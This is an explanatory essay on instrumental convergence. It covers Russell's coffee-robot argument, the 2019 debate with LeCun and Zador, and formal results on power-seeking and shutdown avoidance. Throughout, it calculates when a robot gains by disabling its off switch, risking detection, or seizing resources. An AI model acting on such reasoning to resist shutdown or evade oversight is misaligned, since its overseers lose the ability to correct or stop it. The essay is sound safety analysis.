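# Whether AI systems rewarded for results tend toward extreme strategies, and whether limited tasks stay limited

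## The coffee robot and what the dispute is about

Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals give reasons for the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. If the claim is true, a machine could come into conflict with the people who run it even if nobody gave it a hostile goal. The best-known illustration comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, published in Scientific American in 2016, he imagined a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch coffee once it is off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to kill anyone who might get in the way. This incentive comes from the task itself and does not require a built-in survival instinct.

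The coffee robot example is interesting because the errand is so small. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) retells an older thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent robot with the goal of making paper clips turns the whole world into a paper clip factory. If Russell is right about the coffee robot, people can't prevent extreme behavior just by avoiding goals with no upper limit, because a robot with a modest job may resort to it too.

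An extreme strategy is a way of raising success at a task that the person who set the task would not accept, such as disabling a supervisor, taking outside resources or breaking into another system. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, gave a general reason to expect such strategies. When a system optimises an objective that depends on only some of the variables it can affect, it will often push the others to extreme values. The coffee robot's objective covers coffee and leaves out the person standing near the switch. Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a clearer example, in which the solution with the most smiles is also the one with the smallest smiles. Russell's "often" is an important qualifier, because the coffee robot's objective also leaves out the colour of the office walls, and the robot gains nothing by repainting them.

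### The exchange of September 2019

On September 26, 2019, Tony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, published the opinion piece *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. It argues that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate history. Zador and LeCun argued that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, but machines never went through that process, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose.

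This doesn't answer Russell, who had never appealed to instinct. A commenter pointed this out when LeCun shared the piece on Facebook, and Russell then joined the thread, which is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

Russell put his case as a claim about a toy Markov decision process, a model that lists the situations a system can be in, the actions open to it in each, the chances of what happens next, and the reward, a number that scores what the system does. In his version, only fetching the coffee earns reward. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the optimal solution necessarily includes pressing the button, and he called this "a simple mathematical observation". Within the model, his claim seems hard to dispute, at least if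 the button works and pressing it takes no time. The robot loses no reward by pressing it and removes a risk to the coffee.

LeCun replied that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself and you can turn it off. He said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, which penalise behaviour people don't want, and that they would also keep a way to add new terms when unforeseen trouble appeared. He also argued that any machine is vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine built only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing resources.

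Even if LeCun is right about delivery, the robot has a reason to resist shutdown until the coffee arrives, which is when somebody might want to stop it. The safeguard terms are a stronger answer because they change the objective, and Russell's result depends on the objective. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, made a similar argument. She wrote that it would be odd to give a robot the ability to kill people or block its own shutdown without also giving it priorities from which it could tell that coffee isn't worth a life. She granted that this remained a research problem. Richard Mallah, who also took part, doubted that designers could list all the caveats, and he expected commercial pressure to lead companies to release systems before they were safe enough.

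Zador objected to the word "optimal", arguing that killing people would hardly ever be a robot's best plan. A robot that isn't omnipotent would run a considerable risk by attacking people, who may retaliate or may already have built well-armed robots to protect themselves. An omnipotent robot would have endless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He compared killing people to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is a solution but not one anybody would naturally choose.

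Russell answered that he had defined a model and stated what was optimal in it, and that Zador was changing the model. That's correct, but Zador's point still holds for offices with real people in them. Russell also noted that the force field would create a robot nobody can ever switch off, which is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. Zador seems to have conceded more than he meant to, since violence may be a rare solution while extreme strategies as a class are not rare.

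The closest the thread came to evidence was the example of Facebook. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier, and he offered this as an example of people correcting an objective once its side effects show. Russell took the same facts as proof that competent people do put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. Both readings seem fair, but the case is a poor test of the coffee argument because no recommendation algorithm tried to stop the engineers from changing it.

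Yoshua Bengio, the head of the Mila research institute in Montreal, tried to identify the disagreement that remained after the misunderstandings were cleared up. Everyone agreed that the objective people write down can differ from what they want. The question was whether people can manage that gap. Bengio suspected that LeCun and Zador would settle for a 99.9% probability of fixing it, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when the stakes were existential. LeCun ended with a similar position, proposing that both sides could agree that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives and that people must therefore be able to update objectives. But he doubted that anyone would inadvertently build a system with a bad objective, no way of changing it, and enough power to threaten humanity.

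### Optimal behaviour and learned behaviour

Late in the thread, LeCun made a different kind of objection. He said that engineers train essentially all AI systems in advance and that the systems then carry out their tasks "with no regards to the objective", so they cannot spontaneously depart from what they learned. This objection concerns what a robot would do after training rather than what would be best for the coffee robot, and a few terms help to distinguish the two.

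A policy is the rule by which a system picks its next action in each situation. A coffee robot's policy might be to fill the machine if it is empty, wait if somebody blocks the corridor, and otherwise keep walking. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward in a given model, meaning the average over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is. The model determines which policy is optimal, whether or not any real machine follows it. Russell's button-pressing robot follows an optimal policy by definition.

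Real systems get their policies from training. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries things out, and actions followed by high reward become more likely. Quanta Magazine describes a neural network that learned Atari games from scratch this way, with the score as its reward, and found new tricks as it went. A coffee robot trained like this would have to press the button during training, or do something similar enough, before reward could strengthen the habit. It might never do either. Or it might learn a more general skill, such as working out what stands between it and the coffee, and then press a button it had never seen before.

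Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce what people wrote or did, and it may not involve reward at all. A robot trained on recordings of office assistants would mostly act as they do, and office assistants don't disable their colleagues to get coffee. Even in reinforcement learning, reward is a number the training process uses, and the finished system doesn't necessarily seek it. Even if a policy scores highest, we need a further argument about training to conclude that the machine will follow it.

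### Four ways to limit a task

LeCun's first two points both amount to the claim that real tasks have limits. A bounded task has a limit on the amount wanted, the time allowed, the means permitted or the effort spent. These limits are separate, and each leaves something unrestricted.

| Limit | Coffee instruction | What the robot could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | One cup; a second earns nothing | Disable the off switch to make the one cup more certain |
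| Time | Only coffee that arrives before ten counts | Anything quick enough to help before ten |
| Means | Use the office machine and leave the off switch alone | Lock the door so that nobody can reach the switch |
| Effort | Use no more energy than one trip to the kitchen takes | Press a button, which takes almost none |

Limiting how much an AI system has to achieve doesn't necessarily limit how much effort it puts in. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* shows why, using the enchanted broomstick from Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice. Suppose the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock, and 0 otherwise. It can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, because its cameras or memory might be faulty. Each extra bucket makes success very slightly more probable, so a broomstick that maximises its expected score keeps adding water until the workshop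 floods.

The coffee robot is in the same position. Even if it is 99.9% sure that the cup is on the desk, it still has some reason to check again, brew a spare and keep away anybody who might take the cup. LeCun's claim that self-preservation ends on delivery therefore holds only if the request for one cup also has a deadline after which nothing counts, or if the robot stops when it is sure enough.

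Arbital describes a robot of that last kind, a satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected score is at least 0.95. It has no need to keep increasing its effort, but it could still flood the workshop, since flooding also fills the cauldron and its actions after one o'clock don't affect the score.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025) that a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to break into extra computers, however useful they would be. A short deadline therefore protects fairly well against slow strategies such as building up resources, but hardly at all against quick ones such as pressing Russell's button. The safeguard terms LeCun had in mind and Rossi's priorities mostly limit the means a system can use.

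### Four questions in place of one

Alex Turner, who in 2019 was working on theorems about how many goals favour gaining power, later reviewed the exchange and found it badly confused. He often agreed with Russell and Bengio and thought that LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points. But he complained that nobody had specified the environment under discussion, which goals the machine might have, or how probable each goal was. They needed these details to argue about something definite, namely how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, or that a system learns to seek it.

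This is a little unfair to Russell, who did specify an environment and a goal. But he used a toy environment with a single goal, and he gave the others no reason to think it resembled the real world in the ways that mattered. Zador then changed the environment, LeCun changed the goal, and each thought he was answering Russell. Much of the disagreement is easier to follow when split into four questions.

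1. Is the extreme strategy optimal? One can answer this only for a stated model, with its actions, chances and rewards written down. Russell answered it for one model. To say anything about machines in general, one has to know how the answer varies across models and across goals.

2. Would training produce a system that takes it? LeCun thought not, at least for the systems of 2019, which he said could not come up with new strategies in the real world. That part of his case has aged. By early 2025 Carlsmith judged that existing AI agents already met many of the conditions for seeking power on purpose, which include making plans, choosing between them by their results and carrying them out. Training can also work in the other direction and leave a system averse to an extreme strategy even where it would pay. That aversion is learned restraint.

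3. Does it pay in the world as it is? An extreme strategy pays when the expected reward it adds exceeds its expected cost, including the cost of getting caught or failing. This was Zador's subject. If there is one chance in a hundred that somebody switches the robot off, disabling the switch is worth at most a hundredth of a cup of coffee, and it would not take much risk of retaliation to outweigh that. Carlsmith, who takes the danger seriously, thinks that writers on the subject, himself included, have too often been vague here. Some incentive to seek power isn't enough; one has to compare the whole gamble with the best ordinary alternative.

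4. Would limits hold as capability grows? LeCun expected people to correct objectives as problems appeared, and to build equally powerful systems to help with the job. Bengio worried that smarter agents find it easier to exploit a gap in their objective, that the damage grows with their power, and that people may get little warning. A rule that works on a robot with two arms and a coffee machine may fail on one that can think of routes its designers did not.

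Someone can agree with Russell on the first question and with Zador on the third without contradiction, and perhaps most careful readers of the thread will. Answering "no" to the third question also doesn't settle the second, because a system may take an extreme route even when doing so works against its goal. It may misjudge its chances, or training may have rewarded something similar in a setting where nobody was likely to retaliate.

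## When disabling the off switch is the best way to fetch coffee

Russell described his Markov decision process in a Facebook comment without giving numbers. If we supply them, we can check how widely his conclusion holds.

Suppose fetching the coffee takes ten steps, and at each step there is a 1% chance that somebody switches the robot off for good. At each step the robot can either walk, which brings the coffee one step closer, or use the step to disable the switch, which ends the risk but brings the coffee no closer. The robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and nothing for anything else. The arithmetic is the same whether the robot disables its switch or, as in Russell's version, the human.

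| State | Action | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Switch working, k steps to go | Walk | 99%: k − 1 steps to go. 1%: off |
| Switch working, k steps to go | Disable the switch | 99%: switch disabled, still k steps to go. 1%: off |
| Switch disabled, k steps to go | Walk | k − 1 steps to go, with certainty |
| Delivered | None | Reward of 1, and the task ends |
| Off | None | No reward, and the task ends |

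We find the optimal policy by working backwards from delivery. With one step to go, walking succeeds 99% of the time. Disabling the switch first also succeeds 99% of the time, because only the step spent on the switch carries the 1% risk. With two steps to go, walking succeeds 98.01% of the time (0.99²), while disabling the switch first still succeeds 99% of the time. The gap widens with distance. At the start, ten steps out, walking succeeds about 90.4% of the time (0.99¹⁰), compared with 99% for disabling the switch first.

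So the optimal policy is to disable the switch immediately and then walk, because waiting would add another risky step. Russell's conclusion follows even though the rewards contain nothing about survival.

### The chance of getting caught

Zador objected that people might fight back. We can model this as a probability d that somebody notices the robot disabling the switch and ends the attempt, so that no coffee arrives. Disabling the switch then gets the coffee with probability 0.99 × (1 − d), which beats walking only if it is more than 0.99¹⁰. Dividing both sides by 0.99 gives 1 − d > 0.99⁹, so d must be below about 8.6%.

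Both plans begin with one risky step. The walking robot then faces nine more, and 0.99⁹ is its chance of getting through all nine without being switched off. After the first step, the robot that disables its off switch faces only the chance of getting caught. Disabling the switch is the better plan when getting caught is less likely than being switched off during those nine steps.

| Chance of switch-off per step | Success if it walks | Success if it disables unnoticed | Break-even chance of getting caught |
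|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.9% | 90% | 61.3% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 99% | 8.6% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 99.90% | 99.99% | 0.09% |

Even an attempt that will probably be caught can be the robot's best plan if somebody is about to switch it off, whereas tampering in an office where people rarely touch the switch makes sense only if the robot is almost certain not to be caught. These figures also assume that a robot that gets caught loses only the one cup. If it also faced a penalty worth nine cups, the break-even chances of getting caught would all be a tenth of those in the table.

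Disabling the switch also has to beat the best alternative, which may not be walking the usual route. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco, which you have no reason to buy if somebody else sells one for $400. If the coffee robot can take a five-step shortcut, it succeeds 95.1% of the time without touching the switch, and the break-even chance of getting caught drops from 8.6% to 3.9%. Many arguments about extreme strategies compare them only with doing nothing, which makes the strategies look better than they are.

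### The payoff condition

The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let p be the chance of switch-off at each step, n the number of steps, d the chance of getting caught, and c any other cost of disabling the switch, measured in cups of coffee. Disabling pays when

(1 − p)(1 − d) − c > (1 − p)ⁿ

which we can rearrange as

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ > d(1 − p) + c.

Disabling the off switch benefits the coffee robot when the reward this adds if nobody notices is greater than the expected loss. The expected loss combines the risk of getting caught and losing the cup with any other downsides of disabling the switch.

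Russell said that the robot would "necessarily" press the button if the human had any chance, "however small", of switching it off. If d and c are both zero, he is right for any trip longer than one step, since the left side is then positive for every p above zero. But if either has a fixed positive value, the claim fails for small enough p, because the left side is then roughly (n − 1) × p and shrinks with p while the right side does not. If disabling the switch reduces the payoff by a hundredth of a cup, the robot leaves it alone once the chance of switch-off falls below about 0.11% per step. In an interview quoted in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell said that "any risk to the coffee has to be countered". The payoff condition implies the weaker claim that a risk is worth countering when the countermeasure reduces the expected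 payoff by less than the risk does.

In this model, late coffee earns as much as early coffee, so the robot loses no reward by taking an extra step to disable the switch. With a deadline at step ten, a robot that takes the extra step arrives at step eleven and earns nothing. Moving the deadline to step eleven fully restores the incentive to disable the switch.

Formal papers often also assume that an agent can disable its off switch without penalty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an optimal agent resists shutdown whenever carrying on has a strictly higher value than being off. The agent in that proof chooses directly between "off" and "not off", so refusing carries no penalty. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which Russell co-wrote with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, studies a robot that can act straight away, switch itself off, or propose an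 action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. If the human chooses at random, waiting is never better for the robot than the better of the other two options. The paper notes that a penalty for disabling the switch would complicate the model, and leaves its effect on the robot's incentives for future work.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small grid environment in which a robot has to take a longer route to disable its off switch. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, and each step subtracts 1. One tile on the short route has a 50% chance of freezing the robot until the episode ends at step 100. The longer route passes a button that removes this risk. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the environment, reports that the short route earns 42 points in 8 steps if the robot doesn't freeze,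 and the route past the button earns 38 points in 12 steps. A frozen robot finishes with −100, so the short route averages −29 and the longer route is far better. But the detour lowers the score by only 4 points, while freezing lowers it by 142, so the highest-scoring policy would leave the button alone if the chance of freezing were below about 2.8%.

### Changing what the robot is paid for

LeCun's safeguard terms enter the payoff condition through c. If the objective subtracts a penalty whenever the robot disables its switch, a penalty of a tenth of a cup is enough at a 1% risk per step, because disabling the switch gains the robot at most 0.086 of a cup. A penalty of one cup is enough for any risk and any distance, because no action can raise the probability of success by more than 1. So for a single cup of coffee, LeCun was right that a simple term can remove the incentive. It is harder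 to write a term that covers every way of avoiding the switch. Arbital gives the example of a system whose objective includes having an off switch, but which builds successors without one.

LeCun also said in the thread that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired objectives. The coffee model partly supports this, since the reason to disable the switch is worth less than a tenth of the reason to fetch coffee. But a maximiser chooses the higher-scoring option however small the difference, so even a weak reason to disable the switch is enough unless something outweighs it.

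*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a more general theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents that can prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, leave it alone or press it themselves. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it reliably chooses to prevent the press. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about what follows, and not about whether it has tampered with the button. In the coffee model, this means that disabling the switch carries no penalty of its own.

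Thorstad objects that an agent that cares about human preferences would not be indifferent to tampering after a human had asked it to shut down. The request is also evidence that carrying on may lead to something bad, whereas the 1% in the coffee model is pure chance and gives the robot no such evidence. I think both points succeed as objections to applying the theorem to real machines, but they don't refute the theorem itself. The remaining question is whether a real system would care about human preferences in that way.

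Another way to change the objective is to reward the robot for being off. If being switched off is worth b cups to the robot, the advantage of disabling the switch shrinks to (1 − b) times what it was. A reward of half a cup cuts it from 8.6 to 4.3 percentage points, and the optimal policy stays the same. *Enter the Matrix* (2017), a paper on robots that people can safely interrupt, also warns that too small a reward leaves the best decision unchanged. If the reward is above one cup, the robot gets more from being off than on, so it has a reason to get itself switched off.

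At exactly one cup the two plans tie, so tiny considerations decide between them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) analyzes a similar tie. If avoiding the button takes a little effort, the robot accepts shutdown. But if the button's parts or computing power could be useful for something else, the robot gains slightly by getting rid of the button.

### Delivered coffee and endless jobs

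LeCun's point about delivered coffee holds in the model. After delivery the robot has collected all the reward it can get, so a working switch can't reduce it, and any drawback to tampering is enough to make the robot leave the switch alone. The incentive to tamper also weakens as the robot nears delivery. The break-even chance of getting caught is 3.9% with five steps to go, 1% with two, and zero with one. The robot has the most to gain from tampering at the beginning, before anybody has seen it do anything wrong.

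Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, analyses a job that never ends, such as fetching coffee indefinitely. The machine earns a reward r for each step of work, and at every step there is a chance p that it is permanently shut down. It can end this risk forever by taking control, which uses up one step and gives up a one-off amount C of reward. The machine discounts future rewards, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Staying under human control is worth r / (1 − γ(1 − p)), and taking control is worth γr / (1 − γ) − C.

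With γ at 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, the machine would accept a penalty of up to 48.75 steps' worth of reward to remove the risk. With γ at 0.9 and a 10% chance, it would accept up to 3.74. With γ at 0.5 and a 50% chance, it would not remove the risk even without a penalty, because the step of work it would lose is worth more than the future reward it would protect. The same holds with γ at 0.99 if the chance of shutdown falls to 0.01% per step. So even here, "however small" is too strong for a fixed discount.

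Saklakov calls 1% per step a modest chance of shutdown, but over a hundred steps it comes to 63%. He also assumes that the attempt to take control always succeeds, which leaves out Zador's objection. If a failed attempt ends the machine's rewards and trying has no other downside, the patient machine facing a 1% risk breaks even at a 49% chance of failure. The robot with a single cup to deliver broke even at only 8.6%, because a longer job justifies taking a much bigger risk.

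For a single cup, both plans deliver the coffee at nearly the same time, so the discount matters only because disabling the switch delays delivery by one step. With a 1% risk of shutdown per step and no chance of getting caught, disabling the switch is the better plan if γ is above about 0.914. With a risk of 0.01%, γ has to be above about 0.9991, so even a slight preference for earlier coffee is enough to make the machine leave the switch alone. In Saklakov's endless job, by contrast, the discount determines how much future reward is at stake. As γ approaches 1, that amount grows without limit, and for any fixed risk of shutdown it eventually outweighs any fixed drawback of disabling the switch. A patient enough machine would try to disable it even with a 90% chance of failure. Russell's claim is therefore much more robust for a very patient machine with an endless job than for the errand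 he chose to illustrate it.

### The cauldron

A one-off task can be unsafe even if its reward has a ceiling and the switch is out of reach. The enchanted broomstick, for example, floods the workshop although its score can never exceed 1. Nate Soares (2017), then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of safe AI, used the same example in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk at Google.

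In his version, Mickey Mouse programs the broom with a score that leaves out other things he cares about, such as a dry floor. Even when the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it still has a use for spare resources, because the cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim.

Suppose each further bucket halves the remaining doubt. The first bucket raises the probability of success by 0.05 percentage points, the second by 0.025, the third by 0.0125, and so on. However many buckets the broom pours, they add less than 0.1 percentage points in total. But every bucket adds something, so a maximiser should never stop pouring.

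A ceiling on the score bounds the reward, but not necessarily the effort. Effort is bounded if, after some amount of work, more work no longer improves the expected score. The cauldron's score has a ceiling of 1, but a broom that can never be certain the cauldron is full always has an expected score below 1. Arbital's *Mild optimization* says more generally that if for every plan there is a slightly better one that uses slightly more energy, the machine has a reason to use all the energy it can get.

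A small penalty for each bucket can restore a limit. Suppose the broom loses a ten-thousandth of the value of a full cauldron for each bucket. The third extra bucket still adds more than that and the fourth does not, so the broom stops after three extra buckets. A penalty a hundred times smaller, at one millionth, only raises the limit to nine, because the gain from each extra bucket shrinks so fast.

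Another, more general bound doesn't depend on the halving. When success is already 99.9% likely, all further work together can add at most 0.001, so a maximiser will not accept more than 0.001 in total penalties for it. If the penalty is one millionth per bucket, that allows at most a thousand more buckets. A ceiling on reward therefore limits effort only if effort is penalised. Without a ceiling this bound disappears, since a large enough reward can justify any number of buckets.

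Damage or extra resource use restrains the broom only if it lowers the score the broom maximises. The flood in the story harms Mickey, but that does nothing to stop a broom whose score ignores the floor. Even without an explicit penalty, using spare resources can lower the score if the broom has other work that needs them and the score counts that work. But if the score penalises only the broom's own effort, the broom could create a second broom to carry the water. Arbital raises this problem for machines that limit their own effort, since building a more powerful machine to do the job may take very little work. Designs that accept a good enough result instead of maximising face a version of this problem too.

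A penalty on effort is also much better at preventing the flood than at stopping the coffee robot from disabling its off switch. By the time the workshop floods, each bucket adds almost nothing, so a small penalty is enough. Disabling the switch takes one step and adds 8.6 percentage points to the chance of getting the coffee, so the penalty for that step would have to be about 0.086 of a cup to prevent it. If ordinary steps carried the same penalty, the ten-step trip to the kitchen would incur a total penalty of 0.86 of a cup, ignoring the chance of an early switch-off, which would cancel nearly all the value of the coffee.

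## Theorems on how many goals favour keeping options open

With the payoff condition, we can work out what a robot should do if we know its goal. Instrumental convergence is a broader claim about many different goals, and its defenders often put it in terms of what a capable system would do "by default". To make that precise, we have to say which goals are possible and how to count them. Alex Turner complained that nobody in the Facebook thread had done this, and he proved several of the theorems meant to do it.

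### Three goals in four

Suppose a robot chooses between two doors. One leads to shutdown. The other leads to a junction, from which the robot can go to the kitchen, the office or the garage. The robot stays in whichever of these four end states it reaches, and only the end state earns reward. A goal is then a list of four rewards, one for each end state.

If we draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown has the highest reward one time in four, so three goals in four favour the junction. With n end states beyond the junction, the share of goals that favour it is n/(n + 1).

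The same result follows without probabilities. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, of which 6 put the highest number on shutdown and 18 put it on another state.

This count doesn't measure how much reward is gained under each goal by going to the junction. If going there carries a penalty c, and the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the share of goals that favour the junction is 3/4 − c + c⁴/4. That is 65% at a penalty of 0.1 and almost exactly half at 0.25. Adding more end states beyond the junction raises the share, but never above 1 − c, because no end state can make up for the penalty when the reward for shutdown is already above 1 − c. So whether most goals favour the extreme strategy depends on the size of its penalty.

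### Power and the swapping argument

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, extended this kind of count to Markov decision processes with finitely many states. They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do on average across possible reward functions, if it acted optimally for each one. In symbols,

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

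Here R is a reward function drawn from some distribution, E is the average over that distribution, γ is the discount factor, and V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer influence it. The factor in front converts the result to reward per step. With uniform rewards, the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws, and shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw.

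An option with less power is sometimes the better choice for most goals. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes an environment where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. The same can happen when the option with more power is a slower route. Suppose a robot can reach three rooms from a hall, and can reach two of them more quickly by a side door. The hall keeps more options open, but a robot that prefers to arrive even slightly sooner should use the side door unless it wants the third room.

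Turner and colleagues also define "most goals" exactly. For any reward function, they consider every function you can get by reassigning its rewards among the states. An action tends to be optimal if, whichever reward function you start from, at least as many of the resulting functions favour it as favour the alternative.

The proof takes each reward function that makes shutdown the best end state and swaps its rewards for shutdown and the kitchen. The kitchen is then best, so the new function favours the junction. Two different functions remain different after the swap, so functions that favour shutdown can't outnumber those that favour the junction.

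The swap works only if the larger branch contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that, after relabelling some states, the robot could do everything in the larger branch that it could do in the smaller one. If so, and if neither branch gives access to the other, the result holds for every discount factor. Exact copies are hard to find in realistic environments, so Turner and colleagues also prove a version for agents that maximise average reward per step over an endless run. These agents' average reward depends only on the states where they settle, and shutdown is one such state. If an agent could settle in at least two others, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for instance, a player with a ghost just to the left can reach thousands of different loops by going another way, so most reward functions on the game's states favour staying alive, including ones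 that look nothing like the real score.

But a one-off loss of reward doesn't change the average over an endless run. An agent maximizing that average would wreck half the office to avoid shutdown, as long as the damage didn't limit which states it could settle into afterwards. Saklakov's endless job approaches this average-reward case as the discount factor γ goes to 1.

### Agents that fall short of optimal

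Real systems rarely follow optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing its settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose each setting that leads to shutdown can be rearranged into n different settings that lead elsewhere, and no two starting settings produce the same rearranged setting. Then the settings that avoid shutdown outnumber those that lead to it by at least n to one. Using three swaps instead of one therefore proves the full three-to-one majority for the junction, rather than only that at least half the goals favour it.

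In an example illustrating this, Pac-Man can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple. If death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, an optimal Pac-Man walks into a ghost. Swapping the value of death with that of either fruit makes him survive. A player who picks an outcome at random also survives two times in three. The condition fails for a "stubborn" player who chooses death whatever the settings are.

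The random player tends to stay alive because there are more ways to be alive than dead, even though he isn't aiming at anything. The word "seek" in the title therefore implies little about motivation. The theorem covers a wide range of decision-makers partly because it leaves motivation out.

Turner and Tadepalli's example for learning systems is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are so rare that many algorithms fail to make progress. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, whatever items earn reward, so changing the rewards can't redirect it to another room. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, and that the first room contains a key and a later room contains a sword. The trained agent goes for whichever item earns more reward, so swapping the two rewards changes whether it stays in the first room or leaves. Turner and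 Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable. They thought the agents of 2022 were harmless in this respect because they couldn't learn the complicated sequences of actions needed to resist shutdown.

This seems plausible, but designers can also direct a retargetable system toward safe goals. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results aren't worrying if the system's goals match what people want. Their theorem counts possible settings, but people don't choose settings at random.

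*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only goals that fit an agent's training, to make the results more relevant to trained systems. Suppose an agent has learned to fetch coffee and then meets a new situation where it can accept or avoid shutdown. Many reward functions agree about everything that happened in training but disagree about the new states. If one of them favours shutdown, we can swap the rewards it gives to shutdown and to a state the agent can keep revisiting. The resulting function still fits the training data, but under it the agent gets more reward by avoiding shutdown.

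The swap requires a high enough discount factor. It also relies on modelling the agent as collecting the reward for shutdown only once, while it collects the other state's reward repeatedly. And it works only if training did not determine the reward for shutdown. If people had trained the robot to accept shutdown in a wide range of situations, swapping the rewards would change how much reward it received in training, and we could no longer treat the two goals as fitting that training equally well.

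### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

Keeping options open is different from taking other people's things. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others. The older *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models resources directly.

The model divides the world into regions. The agent acts separately in each one, and its actions can use or produce resources. Its score is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states. Suppose the agent doesn't care about one region, perhaps the one where people live, but can extract resources there with a plan that eventually yields more than it uses, as building solar panels does. If those resources let it score higher in the other regions than it could without them, every optimal strategy includes some extraction.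 This is true even if the agent does care about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give a toy example in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it values 1s in some regions more than in others. If it places no value on a region and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns all of that region's bits, or all but one. If it does value the region, it leaves at most one 0 there and sets the other bits to 1 or burns them. In either case, people who wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s in that region would lose it.

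The theorem is another form of the payoff condition, since it applies when the gain is larger than the loss. It doesn't establish that plundering an inhabited region would take few resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that the agent would trade with people as long as trading gained it more than plundering, but they expect a sufficiently powerful agent to gain more by plundering.

The theorem also doesn't apply to every task. In this model, an action taken in a given situation always has the same result, so a robot that can deliver one cup with the resources it already has gains nothing by acquiring more.

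### Tarsney's version

The philosopher Christian Tarsney wanted a result that assumed less about goals and environments. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) models choices as finite decision trees. Each position in a tree offers a set of lotteries, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about through its actions. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utilities come from an unknown distribution. Tarsney assumes only that this distribution treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of goals, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything.

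An agent is more powerful in his sense when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. "Wider" can mean several things, with different consequences.

| How option A compares with option B | What an agent with random goals does |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery B does, and more | Chooses A more often than B |
| Every lottery in B lies strictly inside the range A offers | Chooses A with probability 1 |
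| A offers everything B does after swapping some outcomes, and more | Chooses A at least as often as B |
| After such a swap, every lottery in B lies strictly inside A's range | Chooses A more often than B |

Survival usually fits the first row. A robot that stays on can choose to do nothing, which has roughly the same effect as being off, or it can do other things. The second row describes an all-purpose resource, such as money, that lets the agent improve on any lottery, whatever its goals. In that case, an agent would also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get the more powerful option, though Tarsney doesn't calculate how large that risk could be.

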